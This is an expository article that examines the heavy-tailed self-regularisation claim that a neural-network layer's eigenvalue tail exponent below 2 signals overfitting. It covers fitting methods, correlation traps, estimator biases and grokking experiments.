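# Very heavy-tailed layer spectra as a sign of overfitting and memorisation in neural networks

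## What a very heavy-tailed layer is, and why it is read as overfitting

A very heavy-tailed layer is a layer of an artificial neural network in which a few directions are far stronger than the others. Researchers detect it from the layer's weights alone. They compute eigenvalues from the weights, fit a power law to the largest ones, and class the layer as very heavy-tailed if the exponent is below 2. The idea comes from heavy-tailed self-regularisation (HT-SR), an empirical theory that Charles Martin, of Calculation Consulting, and Michael Mahoney, of the University of California, Berkeley, have developed since 2018. In its recent form, the theory treats such a layer as a sign that the network has overfitted its training data.

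If that is right, it is useful to the many people who work with networks that someone else trained. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) points out that these people often have neither the training data nor any test data. They do have the weights, and WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that accompanies the theory, requires only those.

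### A layer's eigenvalues and the random baseline

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Most of what a layer has learned sits in its weight matrix W, a table of numbers with N rows and M columns, where N is at least as large as M. HT-SR works with a second matrix built from W:

X = WᵀW/N

This M by M matrix has M non-negative eigenvalues, each belonging to a direction in the layer's input. If v is a vector of length 1 along that direction and λ is its eigenvalue, the layer turns v into an output whose squared length is Nλ. The larger λ is, the more strongly the layer responds to inputs along v. The full set of eigenvalues is the layer spectrum, and its histogram is the empirical spectral density. The average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight in W.

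Before training, the weights are usually random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts what the histogram looks like. If the entries of W are independent draws with mean zero and variance σ², the histogram of a large matrix settles into the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which serves as the random baseline. Writing Q = N/M for the shape of the matrix, its density is

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

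between a lower edge λ₋ = σ²(1 − Q^(−1/2))² and an upper edge λ₊ = σ²(1 + Q^(−1/2))², and zero everywhere else. For a matrix four times as tall as it is wide, with σ = 1, the edges lie at 0.25 and 2.25.

The baseline's upper edge is sharp, so it is useful for judging whether an eigenvalue is unusually large. In the layers Martin and Mahoney (2018) examined in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, chance should move the largest eigenvalue by no more than about 0.02. They retrained LeNet5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, and examined a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. Most of its 500 eigenvalues fit the baseline, with an upper edge near 3.5. A few were well above that edge, the largest at roughly 25, and Martin and Mahoney interpret these as what the layer has learned.

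Larger networks look different. In one 4,096 by 4,096 layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, they could find no version of the baseline that fits. The histogram has no edge at all and thins out gradually over a long stretch, roughly as a power law:

ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−α)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Each time λ grows tenfold, the density drops a thousandfold if α = 3, a hundredfold if α = 2, and only about thirtyfold if α = 1.5. The AlexNet layer has a fitted α of 2.25.

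### Why the boundary lies at 2

Suppose the eigenvalues in the tail are drawn from a power law with exponent α that starts at some smallest value x_min. Mark Newman's survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the mean of such a distribution as x_min · (α − 1)/(α − 2). The mean is twice x_min at α = 3 and eleven times x_min at α = 2.1. When α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite mean.

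Any finite sample still has an average, but it is a poor guide to the next sample because it depends on the size of the largest draw. Newman shows that the largest of n draws grows like n^(1/(α−1)). In a tail of 100 eigenvalues, the largest should therefore exceed the smallest by a factor on the order of 10 when α = 3, 100 when α = 2, and 10,000 when α = 1.5, where the largest can exceed the sum of the other 99.

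The literature is sometimes imprecise about which quantity diverges. *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Hinrichs's semi-empirical theory of learning meant to underpin HT-SR, justifies the special status of α = 2 by the infinite variance of power laws below it. But by Newman's calculation the variance is infinite for every α up to 3, and it is the mean that becomes infinite when α falls to 2.

*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) centres its account on a second way to see the same boundary. If we divide the tail into bands, each running from some value Λ to 10Λ, the sum of the eigenvalues in each band is proportional to Λ^(2−α). At α = 2 the exponent is zero, so every band contributes equally. At α = 3 each band contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, so the far tail adds little to the total. At α = 1.5 each band contributes about three times as much as the one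 below it, so the few largest eigenvalues make up most of the total.

Random matrix theory arrives at 2 by another road. Take a matrix whose entries are independent but heavy-tailed, with a density that falls off as |w|^(−1−μ). When μ is below 2, the entries have infinite variance and the random baseline no longer applies. Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet (2008), in *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices*, proved that the spectrum then has a power-law tail of its own, with exponent

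α = 1 + μ/2

*Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (Heiny and Mikosch, 2016) shows that the largest eigenvalues of such matrices are, up to scaling, close to the squares of the largest single entries in the underlying data matrix. If the chance that an entry exceeds x falls as x^(−μ), the chance that its square exceeds y falls as y^(−μ/2), and the corresponding density falls as y^(−α), with α = 1 + μ/2. A matrix whose entries have infinite variance (μ between 0 and 2) would therefore produce a tail exponent α between 1 and 2. This agrees with the argument about the mean, since the average eigenvalue is the average squared entry, so both become infinite together.

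The correspondence is weaker above μ = 2 than HT-SR implies. Martin and Mahoney's 2018 table also applies the formula to μ between 2 and 4, as the limit for very large matrices. But the variance is finite in this range, and Heiny and Mikosch note that this is enough for the eigenvalue histogram to converge to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the random baseline. At μ = 3, for example, a few of the largest eigenvalues move further from the rest as the matrix grows, but the histogram as a whole still converges to that baseline. The long tails that Martin and Mahoney saw in simulations in this range are effects of finite matrix size. If anything, this makes 2 a clearer dividing line in random matrix theory than their table suggests.

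None of this applies literally to a trained layer, which has finitely many weights and therefore a finite average eigenvalue, whatever exponent someone fits to it. In a real layer, α < 2 describes how unevenly the eigenvalue total is spread over the directions. The individual weights don't need to be heavy-tailed either. Martin and Mahoney use heavy-tailed random matrices to model strong correlations between ordinary-looking weights, and Martin repeats in 2026 that the entries are generally not heavy-tailed unless the layer is overfit. Mathematically, the character of a spectrum changes at α = 2, but whether the quality of a network also changes there is an empirical question.

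### Overfitting and memorisation

Overfitting means fitting the training data in a way that lowers performance on new data. The usual symptom is a large generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and its performance on test data it has not seen. A gap alone proves little. The retrained LeNet5 scored 100% on its training images and 99.25% on the test images, a gap of 0.75 percentage points, and nobody would call it a failure. (Martin and Mahoney's 2018 paper uses "generalization gap" for something else, the tendency of networks to do worse when each training step averages over many examples. The journal version, Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, calls this the large-batch generalization gap.)

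Memorisation is storing information about particular training examples. It often accompanies overfitting but can occur without it. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 50,000 patient records to predict who will return within a month. One patient has a very rare combination of diagnoses and returned contrary to every usual sign. The network learns the general pattern from the other records and also memorises this case. No patient in the test set resembles this one, so test accuracy doesn't change. But anyone who enters the patient's details and gets a surprisingly confident "will return" has reason to suspect that the record was in the training data, which is a privacy problem that accuracy figures would not reveal.

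Martin uses self-averaging, an idea from statistical physics, to explain why a very heavy tail could be a sign of overfitting or memorisation. A quantity self-averages if its value in one large sample is close to its average over many samples. When a few eigenvalues dominate a layer, the layer's total response may not self-average, and may depend on chance features of one training set or training run. A network built from such layers could then fit its training data well but new data badly.

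This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it relies on an analogy between fluctuations across samples of a physical system and fluctuations across training sets. A dominant direction could just as well encode a property of all the data, such as the overall brightness of an image. Martin himself describes the special role of α ≈ 2 as an empirical claim that these arguments support.

### The phases of training

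In HT-SR, the very heavy tail comes at the end of a sequence of phases. Martin and Mahoney treat a weight matrix as noise plus signal, W ≈ W_rand + Δ, and sort layers by how far the signal has displaced the noise. They call the scheme "5+1" because it has five phases plus one degenerate case.

In the random-like phase, the whole histogram fits the baseline, and any signal is too weak to show. In the bleeding-out phase, a little mass lies just beyond the upper edge, and in the bulk-plus-spikes phase, a few eigenvalues lie far beyond it, as in LeNet5. In the bulk-decay phase, the edge starts to disappear. In the heavy-tailed phase, no edge remains, and a power law describes the spectrum better than the baseline. The stable rank falls across these phases. It is the sum of the squared singular values of W divided by the largest squared singular value, and it measures roughly how many directions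 the layer uses.

The extra phase is rank collapse, in which one or a few very large eigenvalues dominate and a large share of the rest drop to zero, so the layer ignores most directions in its input. Martin and Mahoney produced it in a small network by penalising large weights extremely heavily, and called it over-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely, so over-regularisation is nearly the opposite of overfitting.

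Some later papers conflate very heavy tails with rank collapse. *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation* (2023) describes a layer with α below 2 as "overtrained" and in the rank-collapse phase. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) links α < 2 to both over-fitting and rank collapse. The two conditions are distinct, since a random matrix with infinite-variance entries has a very heavy tail but usually no zero eigenvalues. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) stays closer to the original scheme and separates rank collapse from the five main phases.

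### From "smaller is better" to a lower limit

The early papers gave no warning about small exponents. In 2018 Martin and Mahoney trained a miniature AlexNet on small colour images and varied the batch size, the number of examples used for each update of the weights. As they cut it from 500 to 2, the spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they stated that smaller exponents imply more regularisation and therefore better generalisation, and supported this with results from more than 50 pretrained image classifiers. Martin and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of published models in 2020 and again expected smaller α to mean a better model. They noted that nearly all exponents in the original work fell between 1.5 and 5, and set no threshold at 2.

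That evidence could not have settled what happens below 2, because hardly any of the layers studied had exponents that low. In the 2018 survey, more than 80% of layers had exponents between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. In the later comparisons, the quantity that tracked test accuracy best was usually α multiplied by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers. The plain average of α was worse at ranking good models against each other, and more useful for telling well-trained models from badly trained ones.

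The lower limit had appeared in the literature by 2023, and later theoretical papers built on it. *SETOL* says that smaller exponents tend to go with better models "at least for" α between 2 and 6, and calls 2 a critical value. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that lose test accuracy very late in training, α < 2 indicates overfitting and often precedes or accompanies a fall in accuracy. In the fullest version, Martin's paper of November 2026, a layer with α above 2 is stable but its tail may be too weak, a layer near 2 is at its practical best, and a layer below 2 is "overcorrelated" and overfit. Authors agree on the lower end of the healthy range but still disagree about the upper end, for which they use values from 4 to 6.

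Under the new rule, a lower exponent is no longer better once it falls below 2. A layer with an exponent of 1.8 would once have looked slightly better than one at 2.1, but now it looks overfit. This claim is stronger and more interesting than the old one because it implies that the same process that improves a network can go too far, and it gives a threshold for when that happens.

### What the claim asserts

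The sentence "α < 2 means overfitting" contains three assertions that could be true or false separately:

- Layers with α below 2 go along with worse accuracy on new data.
- Such layers reflect stored training examples.
- Someone who has only the weights can use α < 2 as a warning.

The hospital network shows how the claim about stored examples could be true while the claim about accuracy is false. The reverse is also possible, since too high a learning rate might greatly enlarge a few directions in a layer and ruin the network's predictions without causing it to store any training examples. Finding low α together with low test accuracy is therefore not evidence of memorisation unless someone also tests what the network has memorised.

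To be useful as a warning, an exponent below 2 must do more than correlate with overfitting. The fit must be accurate enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, and healthy networks must rarely fall below 2, or most alarms will be false. If the aim is to stop training before test accuracy falls, the warning must also come early enough. In Martin's long training run, the average exponent drops below 2 only after test accuracy begins to fall. He attributes the delay to correlation traps, isolated outlying eigenvalues that distort the fit. A late indicator could still help someone check whether something went wrong in a finished model when they have no accuracy curve.

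## How the tail exponent and correlation traps are measured

WeightWatcher fits the tail exponent automatically. It also runs a separate test for correlation traps, and the result of that test depends on the weights' sizes, not their arrangement.

### Fitting the tail exponent

The tool first computes the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches inputs along different directions. Each singular value s corresponds to an eigenvalue λ = s²/N of X. To find where the tail begins, the tool tries many starting values λmin.

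For each candidate, it sets aside the eigenvalues below λmin and fits a power law to the n that remain. It uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For a power law this has a simple solution:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin)

The sum runs over all the eigenvalues in the tail. If they extend far above λmin, the logarithms are large and α is small.

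WeightWatcher then checks how well the power law fits for each candidate λmin, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap, across all values in the tail, between the share of tail eigenvalues at or below a value and the share that the fitted power law predicts. WeightWatcher keeps the λmin with the smallest distance, along with its α. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* warns that the fitted exponent is very sensitive to the choice of λmin.

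The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant doesn't change α. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026), which is otherwise very critical of HT-SR, points out that several rival measures lack this property. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change any output. It quadruples the first layer's largest eigenvalue but leaves its α the same.

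The 1 at the front of the formula matters when comparing exponents across papers. Mason-Williams and colleagues omit it when they print the estimator, although they take their layer measurements from WeightWatcher, which includes it. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) reports exponents for the cumulative distribution, which are lower than α by 1, so the boundary at α = 2 is at 1 on its scale.

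### An example with six eigenvalues

Suppose a layer's tail consists of the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 10 and 50. With λmin = 1, the six logarithms add up to 8.70, so α = 1 + 6/8.70 = 1.69, which is below 2 and makes the layer very heavy-tailed. Without the 50, the sum is 4.79 and α = 1 + 5/4.79 = 2.04, so the layer's classification depends on a single eigenvalue.

The starting point matters as well. Here are the fits for the full set of six:

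| λmin | Eigenvalues in the tail | Fitted α | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.69 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.50 |

The distance is smallest at λmin = 1, so the procedure gives a tail exponent of 1.69. Starting the tail at λmin = 10 would give 2.24 for the same layer.

In a tail this short, the choice of estimator can also determine whether the exponent falls below 2. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hill estimator, which has almost the same formula but doesn't count the eigenvalue at the threshold. It gives 1.57 with the eigenvalue of 50 and 1.84 without it, so this layer stays below 2 either way. Users of the Hill estimator also set the length of the tail themselves, whereas WeightWatcher uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov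 distance to set it. In a tail of several hundred eigenvalues, the difference in counting is negligible, but the two methods can still start the tail at very different points.

### Convolutional layers and averages

Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, apply small filters across an image. Their weights form a four-dimensional array rather than a single matrix. In their 2020 comparison of published models, Martin, Peng and Mahoney sliced this array into one matrix for each position in the filter. For a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, this gives nine matrices of 128 by 64, with 64 eigenvalues each. Thamm and colleagues instead write each filter out as one long row, which gives a single matrix of 128 by 576 for the same layer.

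Thamm and colleagues call their choice of method somewhat arbitrary but say that similar methods gave the same qualitative results. Hu and colleagues slice by filter position and then pool the eigenvalues across slices. When they tried two ways of pooling in a method that sets learning rates from α, the accuracy of the trained networks differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. These results are reassuring for rough comparisons between layers, but they don't establish that different methods would agree on whether a layer's α is 1.9 or 2.1.

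Many HT-SR papers then average α over a network's layers to get one number. The average can hide the layers of interest, since a layer at 1.6 and another at 3.4 average 2.5. It also gives a tiny layer as much influence as a huge one. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits. The first five layers each had about 500 eigenvalues, and their mean exponents were between 4.1 and 4.8. The standard errors imply that individual networks varied by only 0.25 to 0.4. The last layer had 10 eigenvalues and a mean exponent of 3.8, with an implied standard deviation of about 8, so the least reliable layer can dominate the average in such a network.

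### The shuffling test for correlation traps

The test for correlation traps compares a shuffled copy of the layer with the random baseline. The most recent version is the one that Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, describe:

1. Shuffle all the entries of W at random across rows and columns. The shuffled matrix contains the same numbers as before, in different places.
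2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit the Marchenko–Pastur distribution to them, using the layer's own shape and estimating the variance from the bulk of the histogram.
4. Count the eigenvalues that exceed the upper edge by more than a small margin. The margin comes from the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how far chance moves the largest eigenvalue of a finite random matrix.
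5. Repeat with fresh shuffles to see which outliers persist.

If the weights are of ordinary size, no eigenvalues should lie beyond the edge after shuffling. Any eigenvalue that remains far outside it is a correlation trap. The exact shuffling method appears to matter little, since Prakash and Martin got nearly identical trap counts when they drew entries with replacement, which repeats some weights and omits others.

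They also measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the shuffled spectrum and the fitted baseline. They caution against taking the usual p-values for this distance literally, because these assume independent observations and a baseline fixed in advance. A matrix's eigenvalues depend on one another, and here the baseline's scale is estimated from the same data.

### Why the two signals can disagree

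The name "correlation trap" is a little misleading, since shuffling a weight matrix destroys the correlations between its entries. Shuffling preserves only the set of values, so a trap must come from something unusual about those values.

Correlations between rows can produce a large eigenvalue without a correlation trap. For example, if every row of a 100 by 100 matrix is the same sequence of 50 entries of +1 and 50 of −1, all entries have the same magnitude but the rows are perfectly correlated. X then has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of zero. Shuffling the entries produces a random arrangement of +1 and −1, whose eigenvalues should lie between about 0 and 4, so there is no trap. This matrix is too simple for a power-law fit, but many overlapping patterns of this kind can produce a long tail and a low α in the same way.

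A random matrix of the same size, with entries of +1 and −1 except for a single 50, has a trap but negligible correlations. An entry of size w gives X an eigenvalue of at least w²/N, which here is 2,500/100 = 25. Shuffling moves the entry but doesn't change its size, so the largest eigenvalue stays far above the edge at 4. The matrix's α need not be low, because one outlier has little weight in a fit to many eigenvalues.

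In a trained layer, α mostly reflects correlations between the entries of the weight matrix, while traps reflect unusually large entries. Enough extreme entries will produce a heavy tail on their own, so traps and a low α can occur together. But a layer can also have α below 2 without any traps, or have traps with α well above 2.

Prakash and Martin tested this account of traps on a digit-recognition network that had lost much of its test accuracy after very long training. Its layers had 38.2 traps in total, averaged over 50 shuffles. They then set the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each trap in that layer, and the total fell to 22.8. Large weights clearly contribute to traps, but zeroing the largest ones did not remove all the traps. Prakash and Martin conclude that traps are more complex than single weights. Another possible explanation is that the next-largest weights were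 big enough to produce outliers of their own.

A shift in the average weight could in principle also cause a trap, because shuffling preserves the average. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, associates traps with a large shift of this kind. Their later experiment gives this explanation little support, since subtracting each layer's mean lowered the total only from 38.2 to 36.4.

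### Whether a power law fits at all

The formula for α returns a number for any set of eigenvalues, whether or not they follow a power law. Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted power laws to the spectra of 10,000 untrained layers, each with 512 by 512 random weights. A small share of the layers had exponents between 2 and 6, the range that HT-SR associates with good training.

Thamm and colleagues looked for power laws in two small networks and in the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19. They plotted the local slope of the cumulative distribution along the tail. A power law would appear as a long flat stretch, but they found none that extended to the largest eigenvalues. VGG19 came closest, but its slope corresponds to an α of about 2 in the middle of the tail and about 3 among the largest eigenvalues. They accept that the tails are heavy and regard the fitted exponent as a heuristic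 for comparing spectra.

An appendix by Mason-Williams and colleagues tests the question statistically. They compared the power law with four alternatives. The exponential distribution has no heavy tail. The log-normal and the stretched exponential fall off more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law. The truncated power law follows a power law up to some point and then drops exponentially. Across two image classifiers (ResNet34 and ViT) and three language models (GPT2, GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B), their results for 345 layers add up as follows:

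| Alternative | Power law fits better | Alternative fits better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

(The paper prints 17 layers of ResNet34 in favour of the truncated power law. Its own percentage and the total of 37 layers imply 14, the number used here.)

In 302 of 345 layers (last column), the test could not distinguish a power law from an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. This is weak evidence either for or against power laws, because a test on a short tail has little chance of detecting a difference. The zero in the row for the truncated power law is to be expected, because the pure power law is a special case of the truncated one and can never fit better.

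The answer was clearer when Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 digit-reading networks, which gave them 51,200 for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. In all six layers, the log-normal, truncated power law and stretched exponential each fitted significantly better than the pure power law. Pooling has a drawback, because a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. The tests also treat the eigenvalues as independent. Still, these results and the changing slopes in Thamm and colleagues' plots suggest that a pure power law is at best an approximation.

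An approximate power-law fit can still be useful for ranking layers, but it weakens the case for a sharp boundary at an exponent of 2. If the tail is log-normal, its mean is finite whatever the fitted exponent, so the infinite-mean argument no longer justifies that boundary.

### Errors that can push the exponent below 2

The most obvious danger is a short tail, because an estimate of α from few eigenvalues is imprecise. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law, the standard error of α would be roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Near α = 2, that is 0.41 for 6 eigenvalues, 0.14 for 50 and 0.10 for 100. Under the same assumption, a layer with a true exponent of 2.1 and 100 tail eigenvalues would get an estimate below 2 about one time in seven. These figures are only a guide, because actual eigenvalues are not independent. Thamm and colleagues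 found that neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, as random matrix theory predicts.

Mason-Williams and colleagues gave networks starting spectra that ranged from completely flat to extremely concentrated, and found that α after training closely followed α at the start. One group of networks had lower exponents than this trend predicted, but many of their fits used fewer than 50 eigenvalues, a common rule-of-thumb minimum for a reliable fit. The trend became much clearer when the researchers required at least 50 eigenvalues for every layer large enough to have them, which suggests that at least some of the low exponents had been products of the fit.

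Setting λmin too low can also lower the fitted α, because the fit then includes part of the bulk, where the histogram is flatter than in the tail.

A single huge weight is another possible cause. It adds an isolated large eigenvalue, which can lower the fitted α when the tail is short, as the 50 did in the example. The shuffling test can help identify such cases. If α is below 2 and the layer has traps, refitting without the outliers shows whether α stays below 2.

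Fitting a truncated power law tends to give lower exponents than fitting a pure one, because the exponential cutoff accounts for part of the decline. An exponent of 1.8 therefore describes a different tail depending on which form was fitted, and a boundary at 2 set for one form doesn't apply to the other.

### Errors that can hide a very heavy tail

A short tail can also make the estimate of α too high, and on average it does. If the n tail eigenvalues are independent draws and the smallest is used as λmin, the formula overstates α − 1 by an average factor of n/(n − 2). That is 4% for 50 eigenvalues but 50% for six. With six, a true α of 1.8 gives an average estimate of 2.2.

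In many real spectra, the slope steepens towards the far end of the tail, so setting λmin too high raises α. For the VGG19 layer that Thamm and colleagues describe, a fit to the middle of the tail would put the layer at the boundary, while a fit to the far end would put it clearly above.

Correlation traps can distort the choice of λmin. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes a layer, in a network trained to add numbers, where the fitted tail shrank and α rose to 3.138 after traps appeared. The layer would look healthy from α alone, so a user who didn't also run the shuffling test would miss the traps.

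Removing the largest eigenvalues also raises α. If a tail follows a power law with a low exponent but breaks off early, a pure power-law fit will make it look lighter than it is over most of its length. The user's settings can have a similar effect. Version 0.7 of WeightWatcher added the clip_xmax option, which gives more reliable exponents according to the release notice in Inoreader's *Thoughts on applied AI and machine learning*. The name suggests that it cuts off the largest values. If so, it would protect against false alarms from stray outliers, but it could also raise an α of 1.69 to 2.04. Two people analysing the same model with different settings could then disagree about whether a layer is very heavy-tailed.

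The shape of the matrix introduces a more systematic error, which Hu and colleagues call aspect-ratio bias. The eigenvalues of a long, narrow random matrix lie closer together than those of a square one. For a 512 by 100 layer, the random baseline with σ = 1 runs from 0.31 to 2.08, so the largest eigenvalue is less than seven times the smallest. For a square layer, it runs from 0 to 4. Closer eigenvalues make the logarithms in the formula smaller, which raises α. A long, narrow layer can therefore have strong correlations and still look poorly trained.

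Hu and colleagues demonstrated the bias on untrained networks, whose layers should all look equally untrained. The standard method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, and the final layer's exponent rose as the network got wider. To correct this, they slide a window of fixed proportions across each matrix, collect the eigenvalues of all the submatrices, and fit the tail of the combined set. For example, a 512 by 100 layer might yield overlapping 100 by 100 submatrices. With this method, the untrained layers had almost identical exponents.

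The correction also improved methods that use α to treat layers differently. One of these sets how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model. With 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B deleted, the corrected exponents reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4. Such methods depend only on which layers have heavier tails than others. Hu and colleagues did not test whether 2 is still the right boundary for corrected exponents. It may not be, because HT-SR's healthy range comes from fits to whole matrices, and the correction lowers the exponents of elongated layers. With the old threshold, the correction could reveal very heavy tails that the standard method missed, or it could classify healthy layers as overfitted.

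## Two networks trained long past their best test accuracy

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on test data only after much more training. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, kept training a network that had grokked for about ten times as long as it had needed to reach its best test accuracy. Test accuracy fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. They named this late fall anti-grokking. An extended version from February 2026, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, adds a second network, which does arithmetic.

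The network does well on training data and much worse on test data both before grokking and after the collapse, so accuracy curves alone cannot distinguish the two periods. This makes the experiments a good test of the tail exponent α. If α < 2 is specific to overfitting that develops late, it should appear only after the collapse begins.

### A digit classifier trained for ten million steps

The first network classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs, and therefore three weight matrices. Prakash and Martin trained it on only 1,000 images, 100 per digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 8, which encourages grokking. In the main runs they left out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

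They minimised the squared error with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Each step used 200 images, so ten million steps amount to two million passes through the training set. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and test accuracy peaked at about one million steps.

| | Before grokking (100,000 steps) | Peak test accuracy (1 million) | Collapse (10 million) |
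|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Correlation traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Correlation traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |

(The trap counts come from the 2026 version.)

As HT-SR predicts, both layers have exponents above 2 at peak test accuracy and below 2 after the collapse. The drop is much larger than the variation between runs. Repeating the experiment with starting weights multiplied by 4 instead of 8 gave the same pattern. Average test accuracy fell from 0.89 around the peak to 0.62 afterwards, while α fell from 2.59 to 1.23 in the first layer and from 2.77 to 1.49 in the second.

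The value of 0.9 is odd because the maximum-likelihood formula for α adds a positive number to 1, so its result should always be above 1. According to both versions, WeightWatcher chooses an upper limit λmax for the tail as well as a lower one. A power law with an upper limit can have any exponent, which probably explains the 0.9.

A bounded fit gives lower exponents than the formula does, but the difference is probably too small to matter here. Suppose a bounded fit gives an exponent of 1, meaning the eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the tail spans a factor of 100. The average of ln(λ/λmin) is then half of ln 100, or 2.30, and the formula gives 1 + 1/2.30 = 1.43. Both exponents would class the layer as very heavy-tailed. The two methods would classify it differently only if its tail spanned less than a factor of about seven.

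It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from the traps, because the first layer had seven or eight of them on average and neither version reports a fit without the outliers.

### The run with weight decay

Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, here five millionths. A weight that receives no gradient from the training data therefore halves about every 139,000 steps, or about 70 times over the whole run.

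Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak, then stayed close to it for a long time. The average α levelled off around 2, the value expected in theory for a healthy network. Traps still appeared, two in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer had one trap in both the collapsed and the healthy networks, so a trap doesn't by itself imply a serious loss of accuracy. The collapsed networks' higher count in the first layer may matter more, but at 7.5 ± 5.6 it varies so much between runs that some of them may have had no more traps there than the healthy one.

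This comparison shows that training for ten million steps doesn't inevitably cause the collapse. Weight decay changes the whole course of training, though, so the comparison can't establish that a lower α or the traps caused it.

### Other measures during the collapse

Prakash and Martin compared α with four other measures. The last three in the table come from Satvik Golechha's 2024 work on grokking.

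| Measure | What it captures | Behaviour during the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of all squared weights | Keeps growing, as it did earlier in training |
| Activation sparsity | Share of unit outputs below a threshold | Keeps rising, after a slight dip at peak accuracy |
| Absolute weight entropy | Sum of −a·log(a) over the absolute weights a | Falls sharply |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | Change in output probabilities after setting 10% of the weights to zero | Stays low and flat until some noise at the end |

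None of these measures clearly shows that something has gone wrong. The entropy's behaviour is misleading, because Golechha had linked a sharp fall in entropy to better generalisation. Activation sparsity is similar at peak accuracy and well into the collapse, and it also dips in the run with weight decay, where accuracy holds up.

Still, some of these measures did change. In the run with the smaller starting weights, the weight norm was 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 around the peak and 27.6 on average during the collapse. Someone tracking the norm would have noticed the rise, but could not have known from theory whether 27.6 was too high. α has an advantage here because HT-SR gives a threshold for it in advance.

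Simpler statistics of the weights might have worked as well in this network. In their May 2026 follow-up, Prakash and Martin considered kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest weights are compared with the rest. They report that kurtosis tracks overfitting in a small language model but not in a network that does modular addition, whereas trap counts track it in both.

### Whether the digit network memorised training images

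Before it grokked, the network classified its training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, so it must have memorised details that did not carry over. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* calls this "weakly-correlated memorization". The network's exponents were 5.0 and 2.9 at that point, so a network can memorise its training data without α < 2.

The same paper proposes that a different process, prototype memorisation, takes over during the collapse. On this account, the network stores particular training images as templates and then confuses test images with them. The evidence comes from the leading right singular vector of the first weight matrix, which is the input direction to which the layer responds most strongly. Because the inputs are pixels, this vector can be displayed as an image. It looks like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy,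 and a more localised shape resembling an 8 after the collapse.

Individual hidden units changed similarly. Each row of the first matrix contains one unit's weights for the 784 pixels, and after the collapse, the rows most involved in the dominant direction look like digits. Prakash and Martin also traced the leading directions of the later layers back to the pixels and found digit shapes there too.

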